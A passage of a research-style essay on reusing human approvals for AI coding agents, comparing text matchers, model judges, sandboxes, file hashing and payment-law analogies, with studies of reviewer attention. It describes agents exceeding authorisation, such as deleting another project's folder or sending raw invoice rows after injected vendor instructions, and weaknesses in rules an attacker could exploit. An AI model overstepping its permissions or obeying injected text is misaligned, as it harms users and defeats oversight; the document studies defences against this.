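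The false matches were more common on hard problems. When o4-mini compared a correct solution with a faulty one, it called them equivalent in 5.5% of cases on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. False matches were also more common when the two programs had a similar structure, which is a problem for an approval matcher because an agent's next command often closely resembles the one the person approved. One small model, Mistral 7B, answered "equivalent" almost every time, so its answers are of little use for telling programs apart.

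Sun and colleagues also ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs under the same settings, and its answers were inconsistent for 162 of them (18%). It was wrong on 81 pairs in at least two of the three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash got many of these right, but all three models missed 24. Some of the apparent errors were probably faults in the test, since 17 of the 72 failures examined more closely had problems with the answer key.

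Models much stronger than o4-mini are now available, and most agent commands are shorter than a contest program, so the error rate on commands may well be lower. But a better model's answer of "equivalent" could still be wrong if it comes without a proof, whereas Logos produces machine-checked proofs.

### Is an unpredictable judge acceptable?

People can read an allow rule and test it before they rely on it, but they can't do this reliably with a model's judgement. The model may give different verdicts on the same command, and an update can change its behaviour without anyone editing a rule. When something goes wrong, a company can point to the rule that allowed the action, but a model's explanation of its verdict may not describe the real cause.

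Hostile instructions make this objection more serious. In a test Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack an agent running the company's newest models in auto mode failed. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a command that looks like routine setup but runs a malicious package.

One reply is that text rules are less predictable than they look. For example, Anthropic's `curl` rule for GitHub misses most GitHub pages and matches some requests to other sites. An error in a rule also repeats every time the same command comes up, so an attacker who finds one can rely on it. Users can also print and edit part of auto mode's policy, a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, though they can't be sure how the model will apply it.

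Another reply is that we should compare the judge with what people would do without it. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. That seems right. An unpredictable judge is reasonable for routine work that the user can undo, but a 17% miss rate is hard to accept for changes to a production database. Anthropic advises against replacing careful review with auto mode there.

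### Each approval works once

If a mistake would be serious, the program can ask for approval every time and make each approval valid for a single action. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this by default for online payments, under its rules for strong customer authentication. Payers must identify themselves with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This generates an authentication code that the payment provider may accept only once.

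Remote payments also require dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, this is required because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) leaves the technology open and mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. One way to meet the requirement is for the payer's phone to compute

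$$c = F(k, \text{amount}, \text{payee}, n),$$

where $k$ is a secret key that the phone shares with the bank, $n$ is a number that the bank uses only once, and $F$ is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The phone uses the amount and payee on its screen. The bank then repeats the calculation with the amount and payee in the request it received. If someone has changed 200 euros to 2,000 on the way, the results differ and the bank rejects the payment.

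This also prevents an approval for one payment from covering two. A second transfer of 200 euros to the same supplier needs a new code because the bank has already accepted the old one. If the connection times out and an agent resends the request with the same code, the bank can accept that code at most once, so it also works as an idempotency key.

Dynamic linking works well because the amount and the payee describe almost everything that matters about a payment. A command's text describes much less of what matters, so `rm -rf build` could still delete the wrong folder even with a single-use approval. For a similar guarantee, the approval would have to be tied to a list of the files to delete and become invalid if the list changed, much as a saved Terraform plan becomes invalid when Terraform's recorded state changes.

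Even for payments, regulators have to choose which effects count. The regulation doesn't require the code to depend on the invoice number or the date. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but it need not be specific to each payee's share. Under a literal reading, a code for 300 euros to Ana and 100 to Ben would also be valid for 100 to Ana and 300 to Ben.

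### Reuse written into law

Authenticating every identical rent payment would be tedious, so Article 14 has an exemption for recurring payments. The payer must authenticate when setting up or changing a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and when making the first payment. The provider may then carry out the rest without authenticating the payer again.

This is approval reuse with a very strict matcher, which requires both the amount and the payee to be identical. It avoids the double-payment problem because the payer agreed to a series from the start. But the article doesn't mention a schedule, so the provider still needs to know which payments belong to the series. An extra rent payment in the same month would match the approved ones in both fields.

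Other exemptions compare less, and they have other safeguards.

| Exemption | What must match | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring payments | amount and payee | the payment belongs to the series |
| Trusted payees | payee | the payer authenticates to create or change the list |
| Small remote payments | neither | at most 30 euros each, with a limit of 100 euros in total or five in a row since the last authentication |
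| Low-risk remote payments | neither | the provider scores each payment, the amount is below a threshold and fraud rates are low |

Scoring each payment resembles auto mode because the provider judges every payment afresh from the payer's habits, location and device. European law requires the provider's measured fraud rate to stay at or below a reference rate, and an auditor must review the method, the model and the reported rates at least once a year. The law does not require anyone to be able to predict individual decisions. Companies could hold a classifier for agent actions to a similar standard, with a published limit on how many dangerous actions it may let through. The rates in Anthropic's March post would be a start, though 52 overeager actions are too few to show whether a classifier meets a tight limit.

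These rules are still in force, but the EU is close to replacing them. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, Berryman (2026) reported on 2 November that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote on it.

The compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps dynamic linking and adds a more flexible way to reuse an authentication. A payer could authenticate once for an agreement that sets how often a company may request money and when the amounts may vary. The payer's bank could then make each transfer without another authentication, even if, for example, an electricity bill is higher in winter. Each payment would only need to fall within the agreed terms (containment) rather than match exactly.

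Most of the new regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, but the article on variable transfers would apply immediately. In *PSD3 and PSR*, A&L Goodbody expects new technical standards to replace Regulation 2018/389 and adjust its exemptions.

Agents make single-use approval harder to maintain. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Nobody reviews the individual payments, so the original instruction becomes a standing mandate. In July 2026, the UK government began consulting on its payment rules, including those on authentication, consent and liability. If the law requires a code for every payment, the agent has to interrupt the person each time; otherwise, a program has to decide whether each invoice matches its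 purchase order.

### Confinement instead of approval

A sandbox can avoid most of these questions by limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how Claude Code users can set the limits in advance instead of approving each shell command. The operating system then enforces the limits. According to *Claude Code sandboxing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, they also apply to any programs a command starts, and the user gets a notification only when something tries to exceed them. In Anthropic's internal tests, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

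The strongest argument for confinement is that it doesn't require predicting what a command will do. No program can determine for every script whether it will ever write outside `/shop`. But when a script tries to, the operating system can refuse, and it only has to check one path against a list of permitted folders. The check is the same whether the attempt comes from `rm`, `find` or a program that nobody has specified.

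Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with free network access could send out private files such as login keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Confinement also treats the six later actions alike. If the sandbox lets the agent write anywhere in `/shop`, then `rm -r -f ./build`, `find build -delete` and the other four all run without a prompt, whereas single-use approval would prompt for all six. The sandbox never interrupts the person needlessly, but it also lets the agent delete `dist` and another package's `build` folder, which the original approval didn't cover. Someone who gives the agent write access to `/shop` in effect accepts that it may delete anything there.

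That can be a sensible choice if the files are easy to restore. Version control helps with source code, but projects commonly exclude `build` folders from it, so it might not restore the handwritten scripts in the other package. A snapshot of the whole folder before each session would restore them, but it would use some disk space.

### What confinement costs and what still gets through

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic describes them as safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. An agent that installs packages needs to reach a package server, and one that publishes code needs to reach GitHub. The user has to decide on each exception, and each one weakens the isolation. A command can also fail halfway. For example, a release script might update the project's version number before the sandbox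 blocks the upload.

If the user can permanently allow a new domain or folder, the program has to match later requests against that approval. This is much easier than matching commands, because the program compares a destination or a path. But permission to reach a site doesn't determine what the agent may send there.

Some actions run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands. File-editing tools, servers connected through the Model Context Protocol and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) run directly on the user's computer. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts these too. Even then, the agent can leak any data it can read if it has any network access, and can damage the project's code if it has write access.

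Willison draws a stricter conclusion and looks for ways to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. This works well for an agent that writes a program from public documentation, but badly for one that answers customers' emails, because that agent has to read private messages and send replies.

Payments have to cross the boundary too, but a budget can limit the damage. Freshfields (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets", which let an agent spend up to a fixed amount without approval for each payment. A wallet holding 500 euros limits the loss to 500 euros, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the supplier's 200-euro invoice twice.

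## Where the views part: whether consequences can be known beforehand

A person who approves `npm run clean` does so before it runs. The views differ on how much a program can find out in advance about the command's consequences.

| View | What the matcher knows before the action runs |
|---|---|
| Compare the text | the words of the command and the stored rule |
| Compare a canonical form | the words and some state, such as the working directory |
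| Prove sameness | the words, the scripts they start, specifications of the programs and facts about the state |
| Run on a copy | the changes the action makes to a copy of the current state |
| Have a model judge each action | the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls |
| Confine the agent | nothing, because the operating system checks each attempt as it happens |

The first two are good enough if a command's text usually determines its consequences. If the text often omits something important, the matcher needs information from elsewhere, and it matters whether that information exists before the command runs.

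### State, indirection and history

State can change the effects of a command, as the working directory does for `rm -rf build`. It can also leave the effects the same but change whether the person would still agree to them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before the update runs, the company puts the vendor on a blocklist. The update would change the same field of the same row, but the approval no longer reflects what the company wants.

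Programs that store the results of tool calls face the same problem. If an agent displays a file with `cat foo.py`, edits it and runs `cat foo.py` again, the stored result would show the old contents. Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, solve this for agents in training by reusing a result only if every earlier call in the session was also the same. Identical calls from the same starting point lead to the same state because nothing else changes the isolated environment. Up to 70% of calls could reuse a result this way, partly because a model in training attempts the same task many times. An approval matcher in a live project can't assume that identical calls lead to the same state, since colleagues and other programs change the files too.

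With indirection, the command runs instructions stored elsewhere. `npm run clean` gets its instructions from `package.json`, and installing a package can trigger an install hook, a script that the package manager runs automatically. A call to a remote service depends on code that never reaches the agent's computer.

History is what the agent did earlier in the task. Sending a file to an accountant may be routine, unless the agent has just filled that file with records the user wanted to keep private.

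### Two runs that look the same

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) contains a short proof that a decision rule can't make up for information it doesn't receive.

Suppose a person wants `npm run clean` to run without a prompt only if it deletes nothing but `build`. In one project the `clean` entry is `rm -rf build`, and in another it is `rm -rf build dist`. The command should run without a prompt in the first project and require one in the second. A rule based only on the command can't make both decisions correctly, because the command is the same in both projects.

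The rule may make random choices, so let $\mu(d)$ be the probability that it makes decision $d$ on this input. Since the input is the same, $\mu$ is the same in both projects. To be right every time in both, the rule would need $\mu(\text{run}) = 1$ and $\mu(\text{ask}) = 1$. But the probabilities of two different decisions can't add up to more than 1, so no such rule exists.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the errors. The rule's chance of being wrong in the first project plus its chance of being wrong in the second is

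$$(1 - \mu(\text{run})) + (1 - \mu(\text{ask})) \ge 1.$$

Always running the command is wrong only in the second project, always asking is wrong only in the first, and flipping a coin is wrong half the time in each.

This obstacle is different from undecidability. The halting argument applies even to a matcher that knows the full text of both actions and the entire state, because no program can work out the consequences of every program. Here the consequences are easy to work out, but the rule lacks a fact it needs, and unlimited computing power can't supply it. Two very simple projects are enough to cause the problem, and a person who sees only `npm run clean` in the prompt has the same difficulty.

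The remedies differ too. A better prover can settle more of the hard programs, but it still can't tell these two projects apart if it never reads `package.json`. A simple program can do so by reading one line of that file. If the information isn't available, the rule can still be sound by always asking, though this means a needless prompt in the first project.

*Beyond Approved Actions* demonstrates this limit with 38 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair looked identical beforehand, but one also had a hidden harmful effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a very high effort setting, allowed 8 of the 38 requests and withheld the other 30. Each decision applied to both runs in a pair, so the model allowed 8 clean and 8 harmful runs and stopped 30 of each. A stronger model could have allowed more or fewer requests, but it could not have decided more than 38 of the 76 runs correctly. Checking the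 actual effects after execution gave the right answer for all 76.

### What 111 approval records omitted

The proof doesn't show how often two requests that look the same need different answers. Zhang and colleagues measured a related quantity, how often an approval record omits an effect that then occurs. They paired 111 approval records with evidence of what the approved action did. They distinguished six kinds of effect: starting a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container (an isolated package of software) and calling a Model Context Protocol tool.

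Of the 111 records, 40 omitted at least one kind of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of the command, such as that installing packages writes files, reduced that number to 17. Adding the project's configuration files reduced it to 13.

In one example from Vite, a widely used tool for building websites, an agent asked for approval to install the project's dependencies with the package manager pnpm. The approval record listed only that a process would start, but the installation also ran a `postinstall` script and wrote files to the project folder. Both are common, and anyone who knows pnpm would expect the files. However, someone relying on general knowledge of package installation would also have predicted network use, which didn't occur in this run.

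In another case, two agents called a documentation tool by name. Their records included the tool's name but didn't show that the calls would use the network. General knowledge doesn't help because such tools can run locally or on a remote server. A 123-byte configuration file showed that this one was remote.

The figure of 40 in 111 is not the share of everyday approvals with something missing. Sixty of the records came from small test projects built around mechanisms such as install scripts, and 30 of those had gaps. Another 40 came from a control test of how different agents' records were captured, and none had gaps. The remaining 11 came from runs of real public projects, and 10 of those had gaps at first. Adding general knowledge reduced that to 2, and adding configuration files reduced it to none.

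### Predictions made before the run

Zhang and colleagues developed their method for reading configuration files partly on earlier cases, so testing it on new projects is fairer. They chose 18 workflows from 18 new repositories and fixed their predictions before running the workflows. One failed during setup, which left 17.

Averaged over the workflows, the method predicted 92.6% of the effects that occurred (recall), and 94.1% of the effects it predicted did occur (precision). Predictions from the command alone had the same precision but a recall of only 77.0%. Reading the configuration files also raised the number of workflows predicted exactly from 9 to 13.

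The method missed an effect in three workflows, and each was a change to files. When Zhang and colleagues excluded cache files written by the JavaScript engine, recall rose to 1. These misses may be harmless, since most people wouldn't want a prompt about a cache. However, they made this exclusion after they knew the results.

Matching actions by consequence is harder than this test. With only six kinds of effect, `rm -rf build` and `rm -rf build dist` look the same because both start a process and change files. Predicting which files a command will change is much harder than predicting that it will change some.

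The method also produced many prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious policy that prompted whenever the configuration files revealed an additional effect, a mechanism such as an install script, or a warning. It prompted for 17 of the 18 workflows, only one fewer than prompting every time. In 9 of the 17 that ran, the only effects were of kinds already evident from the command, so those prompts were needless by this measure. A policy that ignored mechanisms with no additional effects might do better, but they didn't test one.

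Configuration files are of little use if the important instructions are in a compiled program. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`, which also overwrites a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. A trial run in a sandbox revealed the overwritten file without anyone having to read the program. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, which seems a short delay for information that the command's text and the configuration files can't provide.

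### A permitted action that completes a forbidden workflow

A program can know the agent's history in advance if it keeps a record. The difficulty is working out which earlier steps matter.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable, but sending it would break the user's instruction. In this scenario, instructions in a vendor's note cause the error, though an honest mistake by the agent would have the same result.

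Hossain and colleagues tested four approval interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 for each interface. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organised them around the combined consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed.

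| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it by consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, participants approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests when the information was organised this way than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

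Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rarer and people get used to clicking "yes".

Reusing approvals is risky because someone may approve sending `report.csv` to the auditor when it contains only totals, and the matcher may then allow the same call after the contents have changed. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that could catch this, because it records which files the agent used to make each new file. It caught 69 of 80 test cases in which a violation depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps.

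When the monitor could block actions, the number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But the monitor needs a complete record. When some events were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking uncertain cases reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%.

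### Tying an approval to the contents of files

One remedy for indirection is to store a hash of every file that determines the action's effects. Before reusing the approval, the program computes the hashes again, and if any has changed, it prompts the person for a new approval. For `npm run clean`, it could hash the `clean` entry and any "pre" and "post" scripts, along with the files those scripts run. Hashing all of `package.json` would be simpler, but then every new dependency would trigger another prompt about cleaning.

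Codex already does something similar for hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, it stores the hash of each hook the user has reviewed, and skips a changed hook until the user reviews it again. The documentation describes this as trust in the hook's definition. In its examples, the definition is a command that runs a separate Python file. If the hash covers only the definition, it wouldn't change when someone edits that file.

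Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this problem arises. A deployment file might contain little more than `terraform apply`, while the files that describe the servers and their permissions are elsewhere in the repository. Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public repositories and found that 542 of them changed a file that the approved task reads. The table shows how different ways of storing the approval would have handled these commits.

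| What the approval depends on | Commits that end the approval | Relevant commits missed |
|---|---|---|
| The command's text | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every repository file the task reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

Hashing only the approved file would miss 54.6% of the relevant commits, all of which were ordinary development. Hashing every file the task reads would trigger a new prompt after about one commit in ten, and some of these prompts would be needless because even an edited comment changes a hash. The numbers also depend heavily on a few projects. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 missed commits, and without it the share missed falls to 43.6%.

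Listing the files is the harder task. Hossen checked 30 candidate lists by hand, corrected 12 and excluded 10, most of them because the list couldn't be completed. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, but they chose five different sets of files across 16 runs for a single Terraform deployment. In two of those runs, the set contained no Terraform files, and nothing in the records revealed the omission. Hossen therefore recommends that the program compute the hash itself and get the list from a source it can check, such as Terraform's saved plan or a list that the project maintains. The program can also include whole folders, but then it will prompt more often about unrelated edits.

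Dependencies outside the repository make this harder. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, propose a hash that also covers packages, tool descriptions, models and services. They examined 549 public "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for agents. Of the 526 that had additional files, only 21 mentioned every file by its exact path, so a program can't rely on the instructions to find them all. Their method also assumes that a service provides trustworthy evidence of its current version. Many services offer only an address, which can stay the same when the company changes the software behind it.

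### The gap between check and use

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and assume in a later step that it hasn't changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that an agent using a web browser may take several seconds to choose its next action, while the page keeps changing.

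Checking again just before the action shortens the gap, but something can still change between the second check and the action. To close the gap, the program has to prevent changes or run the action on exactly what it checked. For a script, this can mean making a private copy of the files, checking their hashes and running the script from that copy. The copy uses disk space and omits any edits that colleagues make in the meantime.

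Databases can close the gap with locks. EffectMatch, the system described in *Beyond Approved Actions*, first checks that the approval still fits the current state and marks the approval as used. It then locks the relevant tables and runs the change in an open transaction. It makes the change permanent only if the result, including anything a trigger added, matches what the person or company approved.

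In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 clean ones. On 18 simulated tasks, it typically added about one millisecond. The larger drawbacks are that other users may have to wait for the locked tables, and that someone has to specify each operation's permitted result in advance. The tests used specifications written by hand.

A remote payment service usually doesn't offer a lock or an open transaction. EffectMatch can restrict the request, attach an idempotency key and read the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unknown, EffectMatch stops the steps that depend on the payment, but it can't reverse the payment.

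*Loop Engineering* (2026) combines several of these checks in a receipt that works once, for one version of the code and one environment, so an approval to deploy to a test server doesn't cover the real one. This suits deployments that someone reviews anyway, but users lose the convenience of "don't ask again".

### Measuring what can be known

The evidence suggests that, for ordinary work on local files, a program can learn most kinds of effect beforehand if it reads the right files, and that a trial run can reveal much of the rest. The case for knowing effects beforehand is much weaker for remote services, because neither method shows what the provider's software will do.

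Nobody has yet measured how often this matters for approval reuse. Hossen counted commits, but a commit matters only if someone runs the approved task afterwards. Zhang and colleagues selected projects with install scripts and similar mechanisms, so their sample can't show how common such cases are. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that change a workflow in controlled ways and check each action against permissions fixed in advance. Such benchmarks would help compare matchers, but measuring how often these cases occur requires data from real use.

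A useful study would follow real projects for several months and record the exact effects each time an approved command came up again. Reviewers would decide which repeats the approval covered. The researchers could then group the repeats by the information available to a matcher, starting with the command's text alone, then adding the working directory, the configuration files, the agent's history and the result of a trial run.

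If a group contained both covered and uncovered actions, no matcher with that information could get them all right. Suppose `npm run clean` came up 100 times and twice deleted something the person hadn't approved. A matcher given only the command text could allow all 100 runs and make two false matches, or request approval every time and make 98 false mismatches. If also reading the `clean` entry separated the two bad runs from the rest, it would be clearly worthwhile. If the bad runs still looked like the others after a trial run, the matcher would need to check the effects as they happened or confine the command.

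## Where the views part: how strict matching should be

Any good matcher should let `rm -r -f ./build` run after someone has approved `rm -rf build`, because the two commands always do the same thing. Views differ on cases where an approval probably covers the new action but the matcher can't confirm this. A strict matcher asks for approval again, while a loose one lets the action run.

### The case for asking

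After a false match, the action runs and nobody gets a chance to stop it, whereas a needless prompt takes a few seconds to answer. For any single doubtful action, having even a careless reviewer is therefore better than having none.

Loose permissions also cover a lot that people never agreed to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, collected 50 real sessions from six developers, whose agents made 1,435 tool calls. They marked 291 of those calls as going beyond what the developer had authorised so far. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. A permission for the whole tool would have let all 291 calls run without a prompt. Many of them may have been harmless, but the developers would have had no chance to decide whether to allow them.

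An experiment on attention also supports strict matching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group decided on only 10, because a model had already allowed eight that the task required, and blocked 53.9%.

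Both groups saw all seven unwanted actions. The second group had less to read but did no better. With groups of 34 and 44 people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result is not evidence that removing prompts makes people more careful with the rest.

A third group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the prompts to about 11 per person, but the share of unwanted actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action. Few of the unwanted actions ran because of a rule. Participants had been asked about 133 of the 148 that ran, and had approved them. Yan can't explain why this group approved so much.

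### The case against asking so often

Critics of strict matching say needless prompts tire the reviewer and lead people to adopt broader rules. Much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Claude Code's classifier-based alternative to prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. They approve only 61% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they do push back when they are paying attention. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and most commands are probably safe, so even a perfectly careful reviewer might approve 97% of them.

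To measure attention directly, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for an ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous one instead. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

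Reviewers also seem to become less critical over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. It reports that as reviewers gained experience, their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code went down in the same projects. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but their quality may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

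Developers partly recognise this in themselves. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

### Escaping the prompts

A person who is tired of prompts can also turn them off with allow rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python`, which can run arbitrary code. It's unclear whether those two figures are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed anything, or of those with a rule, in which case about half had.

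Sixty-two percent of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

These figures don't show why people chose broad permissions. Some may run the agent in a container where it can do little damage. But 13 of the 16 people in a user study by Li, Khabra and colleagues said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files.

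Broad permissions also tend to last. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 production systems let users narrow a scope that earlier approvals had widened. A strict matcher that leads someone to write `python *` in the first week may protect them less over the rest of the year than a loose matcher they would have left alone.

### What the tester study leaves open

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. On their own projects, people may be more careful because their files are at risk, or less careful because no one is evaluating them. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

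For approval reuse, the drop from 17% to 5% matters most, and the number of prompts may not have caused it. The announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others. For example, someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and so is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Long sessions may also have involved different tasks, or testers may have been tired from an hour of work, which fewer prompts wouldn't prevent.

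The announcement also gives no number of testers for either group, so it's hard to say how precise the 5% is.

### How many false matches a loose matcher can afford

A simple model shows how much depends on the cause of the drop. Suppose the strict matcher never makes a false match, so every dangerous action reaches the reviewer. The reviewer gets many prompts and stops a share $c_s$ of the dangerous actions. The loose matcher wrongly passes a share $m$ of the dangerous actions without a prompt. The reviewer sees the others among fewer prompts and stops a share $c_l$ of those. Overall, the loose matcher's reviewer stops $(1 - m)\,c_l$, so the two are equally safe when

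$$(1 - m)\,c_l = c_s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = 1 - \frac{c_s}{c_l}.$$

The testers' rates give $c_s = 0.05$ and $c_l = 0.17$, a ratio of about 0.29, so the loose matcher could wrongly pass about 70% of dangerous actions and still do as well as the strict one. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the strict matcher's reviewer would stop 50. If the loose matcher wrongly passed 700, its reviewer would stop 17% of the other 300, which is 51.

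This assumes that showing a reviewer fewer prompts raises their catch rate from 5% to 17%. If the two rates come from different people, a loose matcher does not change either group's attention, and every false match makes things worse. The model also assumes that the actions the loose matcher passes are no more harmful than the others, and that those left for the reviewer are no harder to recognise.

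The table shows the break-even point for other reviewers. The attentive reviewer is hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Catches with many prompts | Catches with fewer prompts | Dangerous actions the loose matcher can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, if prompts caused the drop | 5% | 17% | about 70% |
| Anthropic's testers, if prompts made no difference | 13.6% | 13.6% | none |
| An attentive reviewer | 90% | 95% | about 5% |
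| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 53.9% | none |

With an attentive reviewer, a matcher that passed 70% of dangerous actions would be far worse than strict matching, because the reviewer would stop only 285 out of 1,000 dangerous actions instead of 900.

Broad rules can change this result even if the reviewer never gets tired. Suppose an attentive reviewer under strict matching writes a rule to avoid the prompts, and it lets through a quarter of the dangerous actions. The reviewer then stops 90% of the other three quarters, which is 67.5% of the total. If a reviewer under loose matching writes no such rule and stops 95% of the dangerous actions they see, the loose matcher could pass about 29% of dangerous actions without review and still match that total, since $1 - 0.675/0.95 \approx 0.29$. For careful people, the main danger of strict matching may therefore be the broad rules they write to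 avoid its prompts.

Neither matcher helps much when reviewers are careless. Even if the loose matcher made no false matches, a reviewer who catches 17% of the 1,000 dangerous actions would let 830 run. When reviewers are this inattentive, a sandbox or a classifier would help far more than adjusting the matcher.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose reliability declines gradually. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When reliability started to fall after 25 prompts, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

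The best policy in this simulation is therefore to ask about only some actions. But this result follows from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the curve to data from real people. The 42% also shows that a good setting can depend heavily on how well the program ranks risk, since many of the actions it didn't ask about were dangerous.

### How well a first answer fits later requests

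The break-even model doesn't include how often a loose matcher is wrong in practice. The best field data on this come from phones. When an Android app first requests data such as the user's location, the phone prompts the user, then applies the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same kind of data.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people who used modified phones for about a month. Up to once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers then checked how often each person's first answer for an app and a type of data matched their later answers for the same pair.

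For the median person, the rule agreed about 85% of the time. It allowed some requests that the person would have refused and refused some that they would have allowed. Wijesekera and colleagues consider the 85% an upper bound, because real phones often prompt about harmless requests first and then reuse those answers for more sensitive ones.

The average combines two groups of people. About half allowed nearly all requests or refused nearly all of them, and their first answers fitted 93% of later requests. The others varied their answers with the circumstances, such as whether they were using the app at the time, and their first answers fitted only 64%.

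The researchers also tried stricter and looser matching.

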